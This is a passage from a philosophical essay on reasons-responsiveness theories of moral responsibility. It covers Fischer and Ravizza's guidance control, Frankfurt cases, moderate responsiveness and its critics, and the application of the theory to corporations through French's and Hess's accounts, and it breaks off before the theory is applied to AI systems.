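# Reasons-responsiveness and the moral responsibility of corporations and AI systems

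## What does it mean to be responsible because one can respond to reasons?

According to reasons-responsiveness theories, a person is morally responsible for an action when the process that produced it can recognize reasons, including moral ones, and act on them. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against doing something, such as the harm it would do to someone. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the theory its most influential form in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They had individual human beings in mind, but other philosophers have since applied the theory to corporations. It is an open question whether it also fits AI systems.

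A driver has an epileptic seizure, the first of her life, and her car swerves onto the pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg. Another driver sees a pedestrian he has quarrelled with, knows it would be wrong to hurt him, and swerves anyway, breaking his leg. Both drivers caused an injury, but only the second deserves blame, because his action came from a process that could take reasons into account. He saw the reason against swerving, and he might well have driven on if a child had been standing beside the man or a police car had been behind him. The first driver's swerve came from no such process, since her arm would have jerked the wheel whoever was standing there and whatever she cared about.

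### Blame and the reactive attitudes

Moral responsibility here means being an appropriate target of praise or blame for what one has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives examples of other uses of the word. Someone who says that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine means that it has an obligation. A person who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch, with no reason to expect it, is causally responsible for the explosion but probably not to blame for it.

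Much current thinking about blame goes back to the British philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson thought both sides of the free will debate had misdescribed what they were arguing about. On his view, holding someone responsible means being prone to certain emotional responses, called reactive attitudes, to the good or ill will in their conduct. A victim feels resentment, a bystander feels indignation on the victim's behalf, and a wrongdoer who recognizes what he has done feels guilt. Gratitude is a reactive attitude too. Because these attitudes depend on a person's will, the same injury provokes far less resentment when it was an accident than when it came from contempt.

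Sometimes people rightly withhold these attitudes, and Gary Watson later named the two grounds for doing so "excuse" and "exemption". A person has an excuse when the injury she caused turns out not to show a lack of regard. Others can still demand decent treatment from her. The driver who had the seizure has an excuse, but she is as open to blame as anyone for what she does on other days. An exemption applies to the agent rather than to a particular act. Young children and people with certain severe psychological impairments are exempt because nobody can reasonably demand better of them. Others take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward an exempt agent, whom they see as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

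On one reading of Strawson, being responsible is nothing more than being the target of a community's reactive attitudes, which makes it hard to see how a community could be wrong about whom it blames. Fischer and Ravizza raised this worry. They kept the reactive attitudes but developed their theory to answer what an agent must be like for those attitudes to be appropriate. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) does not insist on Strawson's account of the concept. Being responsible might instead be having something like an entry in a moral ledger, or being someone whom others may legitimately ask for an explanation. He claims that his conditions fit any of these accounts.

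### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually divide the conditions for responsibility into a control condition and an epistemic condition. The control condition requires that the agent have the right sort of control over what they do. The epistemic condition requires that the agent know certain things, such as what they are doing and which moral reasons bear on it. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Aristotle already had both, since he held that a voluntary action must originate in the agent and that the agent must be aware of what he is bringing about.

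Ignorance does not always excuse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, a doctor gives a patient the wrong type of blood because she skipped the routine check of the chart to make her tee time at a golf club. Her ignorance is her own fault, so she is plausibly to blame. If she had checked the chart, but it was wrong because of a rare laboratory error, her ignorance would plausibly excuse her. Philosophers dispute how much an agent must know to be responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists candidate requirements that range from awareness that one's conduct is wrong, all things considered, down to the capacity to become aware of the features that make it wrong.

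Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about control, though recognizing reasons can sound like a kind of knowledge. A person can be fully capable of recognizing reasons and still lack the facts, as the doctor with the false chart does.

### Determinism and the power to do otherwise

The theory grew out of the debate over free will. Causal determinism is the thesis that the distant past, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, it seems to undermine control in two ways. First, only one future is possible, so nobody can act differently than they do. Second, every action has causes that go back to long before the agent's birth, so nobody is the ultimate source of what they do.

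The best-known defense of the claim about a single open future is the Consequence Argument, which Carl Ginet first developed and Peter van Inwagen later made famous. It depends on the idea that powerlessness passes from facts to their consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) illustrates this with poker. Diamond Jim holds two pairs. He has no power over the fact that Calamity Sam draws a straight flush or over the rule that a straight flush beats two pairs, so he has no power over the fact that Sam's hand beats his. The Consequence Argument replaces Sam's draw with the distant past and the poker rule with the laws of nature. Nobody has power over either. If determinism is true, everything anyone will ever do follows from the two together, so nobody has power over what they will do.

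This matters for responsibility because people seem to rely every day on the principle that they should be held responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) states this as its title principle, and a person who pleads "I couldn't help it" or "I had no choice" is, on a natural reading, appealing to it. Together with the Consequence Argument, the principle implies that determinism rules out responsibility altogether. Fischer's 1982 article *Responsibility and Control* points out that this conclusion is hard to resist because compatibilists, who think that determinism leaves responsibility intact, usually accepted the principle just as their opponents did.

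Their traditional response was to reinterpret "could have done otherwise" as "would have done otherwise, had she wanted to". An agent whose actions are determined can meet that standard, but so can people who plainly had no alternative. Suppose that Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog, and that her father, who does not know this, lets her choose between a black puppy and a blond one. She happily picks the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy had she wanted to, but she could not have wanted to, so in the sense that matters she could not have picked it up. Most philosophers in the debate regard this kind of counterexample as decisive.

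### Zappa, Hendrix and Garcia

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle itself. He described a person who acts entirely for his own reasons while someone else is secretly ready to make him do the same thing if he wavers. Philosophers call examples with this structure Frankfurt cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the characters are musicians.

Frank Zappa is playing the banjo in his studio because he wants to. If Jimi Hendrix came in and asked him to play the electric guitar, Zappa would gladly put the banjo down. So far he seems responsive to reasons, since he would stop if he had a good reason to. But Jerry Garcia, who in this example is a benevolent demon, wants to hear the banjo. He would prefer that Zappa play it unprompted, but he has secretly arranged things so that he can manipulate Zappa into playing at the slightest sign that he won't. Hendrix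 never comes and Zappa shows no sign of stopping, so Garcia does not intervene.

Zappa seems to play of his own free will, just as he would have if Garcia did not exist, yet he could not have done otherwise. If that is right, the principle of alternative possibilities is false, and determinism does not rule out responsibility merely by ruling out alternatives. But the case is also a problem for the idea that responsibility consists in responding to reasons. With Garcia watching, Zappa would go on playing the banjo even if Hendrix begged him to stop. So Zappa, considered as a whole person in his actual situation, does not respond to reasons on this point, yet he is responsible.

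Fischer's solution was to look at the mechanism that actually produced the action. By "mechanism" he means, "roughly speaking", the way the action came about, and he disclaims any suggestion that it is a separate thing inside the agent. Here the mechanism is Zappa's ordinary practical reasoning, and Garcia is no part of it because he never acts. Fischer holds that mechanism fixed, leaves Garcia out, and asks what would have happened if Hendrix had come in and made his request. Zappa would have played the guitar. The mechanism therefore responds to reasons, even though Zappa, with Garcia ready to step in, would not have responded to the request. If Garcia had stepped in, a different mechanism would have been at work, and what that one does has no bearing on whether Zappa is responsible in the actual case.

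The hypothetical case can leave Garcia out, even though removing him just when he becomes inconvenient may look arbitrary. The case serves only to bring out a feature of what actually happened, much as we might learn that a glass is fragile by asking what would happen if it fell. It doesn't imply that Zappa could actually have been in a situation without Garcia.

Fischer uses the example of a car to separate two kinds of control on this basis. He steers right, and the car goes right. Unknown to him, the steering is faulty, and if he tried to turn in any other direction, the car would still veer right along exactly the same path. He does not try, so the fault has no effect. He has guidance control because he guides the car to the right, which he would not be doing if a sneeze or a seizure had jerked the wheel. He lacks regulative control, the power to make the car go elsewhere. Fischer claims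 that responsibility requires only guidance control.

### How much rests on the example

Carl Ginet and David Widerker raised a dilemma for Frankfurt cases about the early sign on which the would-be intervener relies. If the absence of a contrary sign guarantees that Zappa will play, determinism is built into the example, and someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Zappa is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee this, Zappa might still put the banjo down, so he has an alternative. Several philosophers have since designed more elaborate cases to avoid the dilemma, and these remain disputed.

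Other critics say that the agent always has some alternative. Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, discusses a voter, Jones, who chooses Gore on his own while a device in his brain waits to make him choose Gore if a certain neurological pattern shows that he is about to choose Bush. Jones could still have shown that pattern, but Fischer replies that an involuntary flicker in the brain is "too thin a reed" to support responsibility. Michael McKenna and Keith Wyma propose a more substantial alternative: Jones could have avoided being responsible, since the vote would not have been his doing if the device had fired. Wyma compares a child riding a bicycle while his father's hands hover around him. The child could not have fallen, but the ride was his own achievement because he could have faltered and needed catching. Fischer answers that Jones would have escaped responsibility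 only by accident, without choosing to. It is difficult to see how the possibility of such an accident could make Jones responsible when it does not occur, so Fischer seems to have the stronger argument here.

The account of guidance control does not depend on any of this. Fischer reports a suggestion from Ginet, a critic of Frankfurt's example, that someone who believes determinism rules out responsibility could accept the core of the account and add a requirement that determinism be false. Fischer wants an account that can survive such disagreements. He does not think people should have to stop regarding themselves as responsible if physicists discover that the laws of nature hold with 100 percent probability rather than 99.

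The notion of a mechanism is a weaker part of Fischer's account. He assumes that people can tell, at least in clear cases, when two actions come from the same kind of mechanism, but he offers no general test. McKenna, David Brink and Dana Nelkin would rather return to the powers of the whole agent. Carolina Sartorio keeps the focus on what actually happened but drops mechanisms, arguing that the causes of Zappa's playing include the absence of a request from Hendrix. The lack of a test matters little for human deliberation, which is familiar to everyone, but it could matter more where people disagree about how to describe the process.

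On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person has the control that responsibility requires when the action comes from a reasons-responsive mechanism that is the person's own. Responsiveness comes in degrees, and they require a moderate amount. The ownership condition is meant to exclude cases like *The Manchurian Candidate*, in which someone else has secretly taken over a man's reasoning. On their view, a mechanism becomes a person's own through a history of taking responsibility for acting from it. The theory does not require determinism to be false, because a fully determined process can still be one that would have gone differently if the reasons had been different. Whether a determined agent is enough of a source of its actions is a further dispute, in which Derk Pereboom and Alfred Mele have compared determinism with manipulation.

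### Organizations and language models

That formula doesn't require a human body or brain either, so philosophers can ask whether other things satisfy it. A group agent is an organization that has goals and beliefs, and acts on them, in a way not reducible to its members' attitudes. People waiting at a bus stop are not a group agent, because the crowd wants nothing beyond what each person in it wants. A company is a better candidate because it has procedures for setting its goals and deciding what to treat as true, and those decisions still bind its staff after the people who made them have left. Its directors may compromise on a plan that none of them would have chosen alone, and employees who think the plan foolish may carry it out anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether such an organization literally believes and intends things or whether talk of its beliefs is shorthand for something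 its members do.

A language model is an AI system that developers first train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might follow. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make the word or fragment that actually followed more probable. After many repetitions, the model can plausibly continue most kinds of text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further to adjust its behavior. They may use examples of the answers they want, or have people or another model score its outputs and change the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Fine-tuning can encourage behaviors such as refusing a dangerous request or raising a moral objection. The parameters usually stay fixed in ordinary use afterwards,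 so when a user's argument changes the model's answer, the change comes from the new text in the conversation.

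## How responsive to reasons must an agent be?

A theory that ties responsibility to responding to reasons needs a standard for how responsive an agent must be. The standard can't be perfect responsiveness, since nearly everyone sometimes ignores a good reason. But responding to a single reason can't be enough, since nearly everyone, even someone with a delusion, would change course for some reason. Fischer and Ravizza rejected both a stricter and a looser standard in favor of moderate reasons-responsiveness.

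### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

All three standards concern what would happen in possible situations. As in Zappa's case, we hold fixed the kind of mechanism that produced the agent's action. We then consider the situations in which that kind of mechanism operates and she has sufficient reason to act differently than she did. A sufficient reason is one good enough to justify acting differently, whether or not it moves her. In each situation we ask whether she recognizes the reason and whether she acts on it.

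An agent is strongly responsive if, given a sufficient reason to do otherwise, she would recognize it and act on it. She is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation, however remote, in which she would do so. A moderately responsive agent need only meet the weak standard for acting on reasons, but the reasons she would recognize must form an understandable pattern and include some moral reasons.

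Let S be the set of possible situations just described. For any situation s in S, let R(s) mean that the agent recognizes the sufficient reason to do otherwise, and let A(s) mean that she recognizes it and does otherwise because of it.

| Standard | Condition |
|---|---|
| Strong | A(s) holds in the situation in S that is most like the actual one |
| Weak | A(s) holds in at least one situation in S |
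| Moderate | The situations in S where R(s) holds form an understandable pattern and include some where the reason is a moral one; and A(s) holds in at least one situation in S |

The last row follows the definitions that Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, reconstruct from Fischer and Ravizza's book. They point out that only the part about recognizing reasons mentions moral reasons. The reason the agent would act on can be of any kind, including the prospect of a fine.

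Strong responsiveness is too demanding a requirement for responsibility. The driver in the earlier example, who swerved into a man he had quarrelled with, had sufficient reason to drive on and recognized it, but swerved anyway. Because the actual situation contained a sufficient reason to do otherwise, it is itself the situation in S most like the actual one. He failed to act on the reason there, so he was not strongly responsive. The same is true of everyone who knowingly does wrong against sufficient reason. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, none of these people would be responsible for what they did.

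Fischer's earlier work used weak responsiveness as a first approximation, but it has the opposite fault of being too easy to satisfy. McKenna discusses a woman, Edwina, whose only reason to help a toeless man named Edward would be that he was wearing a Yankees cap. She is weakly responsive because she responds to a reason in some possible situation, but her sensitivity to reasons is too bizarre to make her a plausible target of blame. Adding more situations doesn't help. If she would also help Edward when he had just been singing a Beatles song, or when he smelled of garlic, she would respond to three reasons, but the pattern would be just as bizarre. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* makes the same point with a shoplifter and gives Fischer and Ravizza's name for the difficulty, the "problem of strange patterns".

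### Matilda at the dance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the moderate standard with Matilda, who is greatly enjoying waltzing at a dance. She would not stop for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000. Suppose first that she would stop for no other sum, not even $1,001. If she would stop for $1,000 because she needs the money, she has at least as good a reason to stop for $1,001. Her willingness to stop for exactly $1,000 therefore doesn't show that she grasps the reason for stopping, and she does not meet the moderate standard.

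Suppose instead that she would stop for $1,000 or more, and for various other incentives. This pattern makes sense, and she meets the standard even though many good reasons would not get her to stop dancing.

To judge whether an agent's pattern of responses is too strange to qualify, McKenna reports, Fischer and Ravizza suggest imagining a sane and reasonable third party who interviews the agent. The interviewer could ask Matilda why she would refuse $1,001. If she said she suspected that odd sums were a prank, the interviewer might find her overcautious but intelligible. If she had no explanation, the interviewer would have grounds to doubt that she was in touch with reality. The interviewer doesn't have to agree with Matilda's values, only to understand how her responses in different cases fit together.

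While Matilda is dancing, someone tells her that her mother has had a serious accident and needs her help. Matilda says she really ought to stop but is having too much fun, and she keeps dancing. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, she is receptive to the reason, because she recognizes it, but not reactive to it, because she fails to act on it. She still meets the moderate standard, because apart from this one failure she responds sensibly to reasons. Others can therefore blame her for staying at the dance.

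### Why recognizing has the stricter test

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, the chapter that introduces their moderate standard, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argue that responsibility demands more of an agent in recognizing reasons than in reacting to them. People who knowingly do wrong or give in to temptation typically see the reason against what they are doing but fail to act on it, and others blame them for that failure. A theory that required people to react to reasons very reliably would start to excuse them because of the fault they are blamed for. By contrast, someone who could not have seen a reason seems to have had no chance to act on it.

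Fischer and Ravizza also claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason. So if Matilda would stop for $1,000, then on their view she has the general capacity to turn a recognized reason into action, and she had that capacity when she heard about her mother. They make no such claim about receptivity. A person may readily recognize financial reasons but be unable to recognize other kinds, so from her recognizing one reason we can infer little about what else she can recognize.

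Without the "all of a piece" claim, the definition would count some odd people as moderately responsive to reasons. Suppose Matilda recognizes that $1,000, $1,001 and every larger sum is reason enough to stop, but would stop only for exactly $1,000. She meets the moderate standard because her recognition follows a normal pattern and she acts on a reason in at least one situation. The strange pattern is now in what she does rather than in what she recognizes. Fischer and Ravizza have to say that she could stop for $1,001 but wouldn't.

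### Agents who see no moral reasons

The moderate standard requires an agent to recognize some moral reasons, which a psychopath may be unable to do. A swindler might plan carefully, avoid detection and change his story when a victim hesitates, but be unable to see a victim's ruin as a reason against anything. Even if he recognizes reasons that concern his own interests as regularly as anyone does, he fails the standard, so he lacks guidance control and is not morally responsible for his frauds. Other people may still restrain him, but on this account resentment towards him is out of place, as it is towards a young child.

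A psychopath may instead recognize that the victim's ruin counts against the fraud but not care, in which case he is receptive to a moral reason. The reason he would act on doesn't have to be moral, so it is enough that he would have refrained if a detective had been in the room. On this account he, like Matilda, is responsible.

Whether a real psychopath is exempt therefore depends on what it takes to recognize a moral reason, which the definition leaves open. He may know that people call fraud wrong, and predict their anger accurately, without seeing the harm as a reason against committing it. The account exempts few psychopaths if that knowledge is enough, but many more if they have to see the harm as a consideration for them to weigh.

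Todd and Tognazzini show that partial blindness to reasons is a problem too. In their example, Tony slaps someone to amuse a friend. He recognizes everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot recognize this victim's. It seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognize. (Todd and Tognazzini make his motive trivial because some people think a vile motive is enough for blame, whatever reasons the agent can recognize.) Yet Tony recognizes a wide range of reasons, many of them moral, and acts on some of them, so he appears to meet the moderate standard.

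Fischer and Ravizza could reply that a pattern with such a hole in it is not understandable. But then Tony's usual mechanism would never meet the standard, and he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he sees perfectly well that her pain counts against it. Todd and Tognazzini consider three ways out:

- Fischer and Ravizza could claim that receptivity, like reactivity, is all of a piece. This is hard to believe, because people do seem to have blind spots.
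- They could claim that anyone who recognizes one reason of a given type can recognize others of that type. This is more plausible. If a man says that he sees why he should have kept a promise to Jim but not why he should have kept one to Jill, he is probably being obstinate. But we can redescribe Tony as blind to every reason that consists in someone's pain, and the problem returns.
- They could add a requirement that the agent be able to recognize the sufficient reason that was actually present.

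The last of these seems right, because it connects the agent's general abilities to the situation in which she acted. Matilda easily satisfies it, since she recognizes that her mother needs her. The corresponding requirement for reactivity would be the ability to act on the reason that was actually present, and it is much less clear that she has this ability if determinism is true.

### The reason that Matilda ignored

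Michael McKenna and Paul Russell both press this point. Suppose that determinism is true and that Matilda keeps dancing even though she knows about her mother. In the nearest possible situation where she has the same reason to stop, she also keeps dancing. She reacts only when we change the reason, for example by offering her $1,000 to stop. But people blame her for ignoring her mother, not for her attitude to money. Her responsibility thus appears to depend on how she reacts to reasons other than the one she is at fault for ignoring.

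The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this consequence ironic and asks whether it is a reason to reject the view. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that capacities generally work this way. When a pianist carelessly plays a wrong note, the evidence that she could have played the right one comes from her other performances. They also never claimed that a determined agent could have done otherwise in the actual circumstances, since guidance control doesn't require that ability.

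The comparison is imperfect, however, because the pianist's other performances are of the same passage, whereas Matilda's response to $1,000 is more like evidence that a pianist can play a different piece. McKenna later offered a solution that he describes as very similar to one suggested by the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji. Haji proposed testing whether an agent can react to a reason by keeping the reason the same and changing her background beliefs. Matilda might have left at once if she had believed that the band would still be playing when she got back. If so, her mechanism can react to the same reason that she ignored.

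This is a better answer than pointing to the $1,000, because it concerns the reason for which she is to blame. It is compatible with determinism, since a Matilda with different beliefs would also have had a somewhat different past. But it makes the "all of a piece" claim less important, and the case of an addict suggests that Fischer and Ravizza should rely on that claim as little as possible.

### Plezu and the agoraphobe

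Fischer and Ravizza describe a man named Brown who is addicted to Plezu, a highly pleasurable drug. Ordinary reasons not to take it don't stop him. He would refrain only if a strong reason gave him "considerably more energy or focus". Brown seems able to react to strong reasons but not to weak ones, so his case looks like a counterexample to the claim that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to all of them.

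Fischer and Ravizza reply that the mechanism from which Brown ordinarily takes the drug does not react to any reason, and that when the strong reason leads him to muster the extra energy, he acts from a different mechanism. McKenna objects that they have no basis for this interpretation. It is at least as natural to say that Brown has one mechanism, which reacts only to reasons above a certain strength. Fischer and Ravizza have a motive for resisting that description. If reactivity can be limited in this way, one reaction no longer shows a general capacity to react, and they acknowledge that this would make their theory harder to reconcile with determinism.

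The Plezu reply also fits badly with their treatment of another case. Alfred Mele describes Fred, whose agoraphobia is so powerful that he has not left his house in ten years, though he would run outside if it were on fire. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, accepts that on his and Ravizza's view Fred is morally responsible for staying indoors, because his compulsion is strong but not literally irresistible. Yet a fire would presumably give Fred a good deal more energy and focus too, so it is difficult to see why Brown's strong reason would switch on a new mechanism and Fred's would not. The verdict depends on where one draws the boundary of the mechanism, and the theory provides no rule for drawing it.

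Mele suggests strengthening the reactivity condition so that people like Fred don't meet it. Fischer is open to this, and proposes that there might be "spheres of responsiveness", so that someone who would react only to very extreme reasons would not be responsive enough to be responsible. He admits that it might be hard to say how strong an urge has to be before it excuses, but he doesn't think this threatens the main features of the theory, since the facts about responsibility are themselves "messy around the edges". McKenna suggests, compatibly, that the reactivity condition could be a good deal stronger and still be weaker than the receptivity condition.

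Todd and Tognazzini report that Fischer has since argued that the fundamentals of the theory can survive without the "all of a piece" claim. He seems right to be willing to give it up. The claim implies that a man who can leave his house only to escape a fire can also leave it to buy milk, and its main attraction is that it supports other parts of the theory. Without it, Fischer needs another way to decide how wide a range of reasons an agent must be able to react to, and he still has to say when the mechanism that reacts is the same one.

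### Where a mechanism begins and ends

We can accurately describe Brown's process in several ways. If we call it "deliberation dominated by a craving for Plezu", it hardly reacts to anything. If we call it "Brown's deliberation", it reacts to strong reasons. If we call it "whatever goes on in Brown's brain", it reacts to everything that has ever changed his mind, including reasons that moved him before he was an addict. A very narrow description will excuse nearly everyone, because it builds the agent's actual failure into the mechanism, while a very broad one will excuse hardly anyone.

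Haji proposes choosing between such descriptions by holding fixed the desire that leads directly to the action and the agent's evaluative scheme, roughly the values by which she judges what to do. He counts desires in two imagined situations as the same if they have the same motivational base. A desire's motivational base, a notion he borrows from Mele, consists of everything that adds to or subtracts from its strength.

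In this test, we keep Brown's craving exactly as strong as it is, for the same underlying reasons, and ask which considerations would still stop him from taking the drug. We therefore don't need to guess whether he has switched mechanisms. If only something like the fear of immediate death would stop him, his mechanism is not reactive enough to the range of good reasons, and he does not act freely. Fischer and Ravizza wanted this verdict about severe addiction, but they had to claim that a new mechanism takes over. Haji reaches it by looking at how many kinds of reason would move Brown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sees no reason why Fischer and Ravizza couldn't accept his proposal as a friendly amendment.

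Haji's test is not a complete solution, because learning of a new reason often changes how much a person wants something. When Matilda hears about her mother, the dance may stop being fun, and her desire to keep dancing may weaken because part of its motivational base is gone. Under the test, she then has a different desire, so her leaving would not be evidence about the mechanism from which she was dancing. But losing interest in a party after hearing bad news is an ordinary way of responding to a reason. The test works best for cravings, which tend to stay the same whatever the addict learns.

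### Rival accounts

Susan Wolf agrees that responsibility depends on reasons but thinks that blame requires the ability to do otherwise and praise does not. In what she calls the Reason View, responsible agents must be able to act in accordance with what is true and good. A woman whose character makes it psychologically impossible for her to walk past a drowning child deserves praise for rescuing one, even though she could not have done otherwise, because the ability to behave worse would not have made her any freer. A man who walks past a drowning child because he is psychologically incapable of responding to the reason to help also could not have done otherwise, but Wolf thinks it would be unreasonable to blame him, since he was unable to do what reason required.

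This gives Wolf a simple answer about Tony, who could not act on a reason he had no way of recognizing. But determinism is a bigger problem for her view than for Fischer and Ravizza's, because any argument that determinism removes the ability to do otherwise is now also an argument against blaming anyone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Wolf replies that physical determinism does not entail psychological determinism. Even if the physical past fixes every movement of a person's body, there may be nothing in her psychology that made it impossible for her to act well. If psychological determinism were true, Wolf would have to conclude that nobody is to blame for anything, but she thinks there is no support for it.

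Dana Nelkin defends a related version of the Reason View with the same asymmetry. She also denies that Frankfurt cases show that someone can be to blame without being able to do otherwise. On her view, the agent in such a case keeps that ability, because the person waiting to intervene never interferes with it.

In *Replies to critics*, Sartorio (2018) defends the view that our freedom is based exclusively on the actual causes of what we do, which for her include absences of reasons. For example, Matilda keeps dancing partly because she enjoys it, and partly because nobody has offered her $1,000 to stop and the building isn't on fire. An addict's behavior has far fewer causes of this kind. If he would have taken the drug even if offered $1,000 not to, the absence of that offer is not among the causes of his taking it. On this view, sensitivity to reasons consists in the actual causal history,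 and we don't need to decide which mechanism was at work or what else it might have done.

Sartorio's account requires absences to be causes, an idea many philosophers find suspect. Randolph Clarke, one of the critics to whom Sartorio replies, focuses his criticism on the idea that people act on the basis of absences of reasons. A practical difficulty is that we would ordinarily find out whether the absence of an offer was among the causes of Matilda's dancing by asking whether she would have stopped if someone had made the offer. Fischer and Ravizza ask the same question, so Sartorio's account may differ from theirs more in what it takes freedom to be than in how we would test for it.

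The remaining alternative is to assess the agent as a whole, although Frankfurt cases such as Zappa's make this difficult. Carl Ginet suggests avoiding the difficulty by considering "the agent as he actually was". We keep the dispositions the agent had when he acted and set aside those he would have had if someone like Garcia had stepped in. Then we ask whether an agent with the dispositions we kept would recognize and act on a suitable pattern of reasons. Fischer calls this a very nice suggestion but worries that it brings back what looks like the problem of identifying a mechanism, because we have to know which of the agent's features to hold fixed when we imagine him as he actually was in a different situation.

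Manuel Vargas, like McKenna in his later work, attributes the relevant capacity to the agent, but he holds that a person's ability to respond to moral considerations depends on their circumstances. A nurse who readily notices a patient's distress on a quiet ward may be unable to notice it during an emergency, and her responsibility for overlooking it would vary accordingly.

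## How can a corporation respond to reasons of its own?

When a person acts, the mechanism in Fischer and Ravizza's theory is usually her own deliberation. A corporation has no brain, and everything that happens inside it is done by people, with or without machines. Anyone who applies the theory to corporations therefore has to say what a corporation's mechanism is and why it is more than the combined mechanisms of its employees. The philosopher Kendy Hess gave the most detailed answer in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (2014). Her account belongs to a tradition that began with Peter French, who argued that a company's way of making decisions can give it reasons that none of its staff has.

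### French's decision structures

French set out this idea in a 1979 article, "The Corporation as a Moral Person", and developed it in his 1984 book *Collective and Corporate Responsibility*. He argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure made up of an organizational chart and a set of rules. The chart lays down who may decide what and who answers to whom. The rules determine when something done by people in those positions counts as a decision of the corporation. Some are procedural, such as a rule that a merger needs a majority of the board, and others come from the corporation's basic policies.

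Suppose a board votes for a merger. One director wants a bonus, another wants to annoy the chairman, and a third hasn't read the papers and copies the other two. If the vote followed the rules, and the merger fits the company's long-standing policy of expanding abroad, then on French's account there are two true descriptions of what happened. The directors voted for private reasons, and the corporation merged in order to expand abroad, a reason that motivated none of the directors.

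In *Group Responsibility* (2019), Christian List calls French's work the classic source on corporate responsibility. Its main limitation is the weight it puts on official procedure. Björnsson and Hess note in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that French counts a commitment as the corporation's only if the corporation adopted it through formally designated procedures. If the foremen at a factory habitually skip a safety check and nobody with authority ever approved this, the habit is not the corporation's on French's account. Yet much of what companies do comes from informal habits like this one.

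### Acme's point of view

Hess's example is an imaginary company called Acme, which she and Gunnar Björnsson later described more fully. Acme is a smallish manufacturer of industrial chemicals. It takes certain things to be true, for instance that industrial chemicals are profitable and that developing new products is a good way to increase profit. Its goals include being profitable and environmentally responsible. On this basis, it plans to produce steel additives, because it expects them to sell, and to do so in an environmentally responsible way.

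Hess calls all such commitments together Acme's rational point of view, a term she takes from the philosopher Carol Rovane, who used it for the point of view from which someone deliberates. The commitments concern facts, what matters, and how to act. Some are about Acme itself, such as what it can do and how it stands with its suppliers. All the commitments must also fit together reasonably well. Profit and care for the environment can conflict as long as Acme can balance them, but a company could not act on commitments that flatly contradicted each other.

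Acme's members are the people whose actions consistently shape these commitments and are shaped by them. They are mostly its employees, at every level, though titles and pay don't determine membership. When members act on the commitments, Acme acts. Members can do this without intending to or even knowing that they are. Hess requires only that they would have acted differently if the company had not had the commitments. A purchasing clerk may order a particular solvent because it is on the approved list, without knowing that the list reflects an environmental policy. If a different policy would have led her to order a different solvent, she is acting on Acme's commitment.

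Björnsson and Hess avoid the question of whether a company can believe anything by calling Acme's commitments "rationally equivalent" to beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, Acme holds the position that steel additives will sell. That position changes when the evidence changes, combines with Acme's goals to produce plans, and affects what Acme does. If responsibility depends only on these features of belief, it doesn't matter whether companies have beliefs in every sense that people do.

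List goes further and thinks that some groups really are agents. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as having goals and beliefs, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. List argues that if a science can't do without attributing some property to a thing, we have provisional grounds to think the thing has it, which is also why physicists believe in electromagnetic fields that nobody can see. Anthony Quinton held that ascribing a belief to a group is always an indirect way of ascribing it to the group's members. More recently, Lars Moen has argued that we can't adequately explain strategic behavior inside a group without looking at individuals. List accepts that some explanations have to refer to individuals, but denies that all of them could be given at that level. Hess's argument doesn't depend on who is right, but it does assume that what matters about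 a belief is what it does. She and Björnsson acknowledge that some readers will see talk of corporate moral agency as a reason to reject that assumption.

### Three ways to form a commitment

Hess describes three processes through which a corporation can come to have a commitment, and she expects all three to occur in any corporation.

The most familiar way is by explicit decision, in which the board takes a majority vote and the company builds the result into its operations. Directors are supposed to reason from the company's commitments rather than their own. Given that Acme seeks profit, makes chemicals and wants to protect the environment, they can conclude that it should make steel additives, preferably cleanly, whatever they personally think of the product. If clean production later threatens profits, they may vote to abandon the environmental commitment. Acme would then have stopped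 believing that the environment is important, even if every director still believed it.

In distributed decision-making, many people each settle part of a question and nobody settles the whole. Companies rely on specialists, who rarely have time to meet everyone else involved. Suppose Acme's engineers choose a process that uses a strong solvent, assuming that the plant can contain any leak. The purchasing department finds a cheap supplier of the solvent. The finance department then cuts a containment tank from the budget because the figures don't show what it is for. Acme now has a production line that will pollute the river if the solvent leaks, and its staff will run the line as designed, although nobody chose that combination. Hess adds that a realistic case would have many more steps, such as those for tax, public relations and supplier relations.

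Distributed decisions also affect formal ones. Employees below the board usually prepare the proposals that reach it, so a board of environmentalists may vote for a harmful plan because subordinates had already dropped the cleaner alternatives. Two companies in the same situation, with equally well-meaning directors, could choose differently because their subordinates proposed different options.

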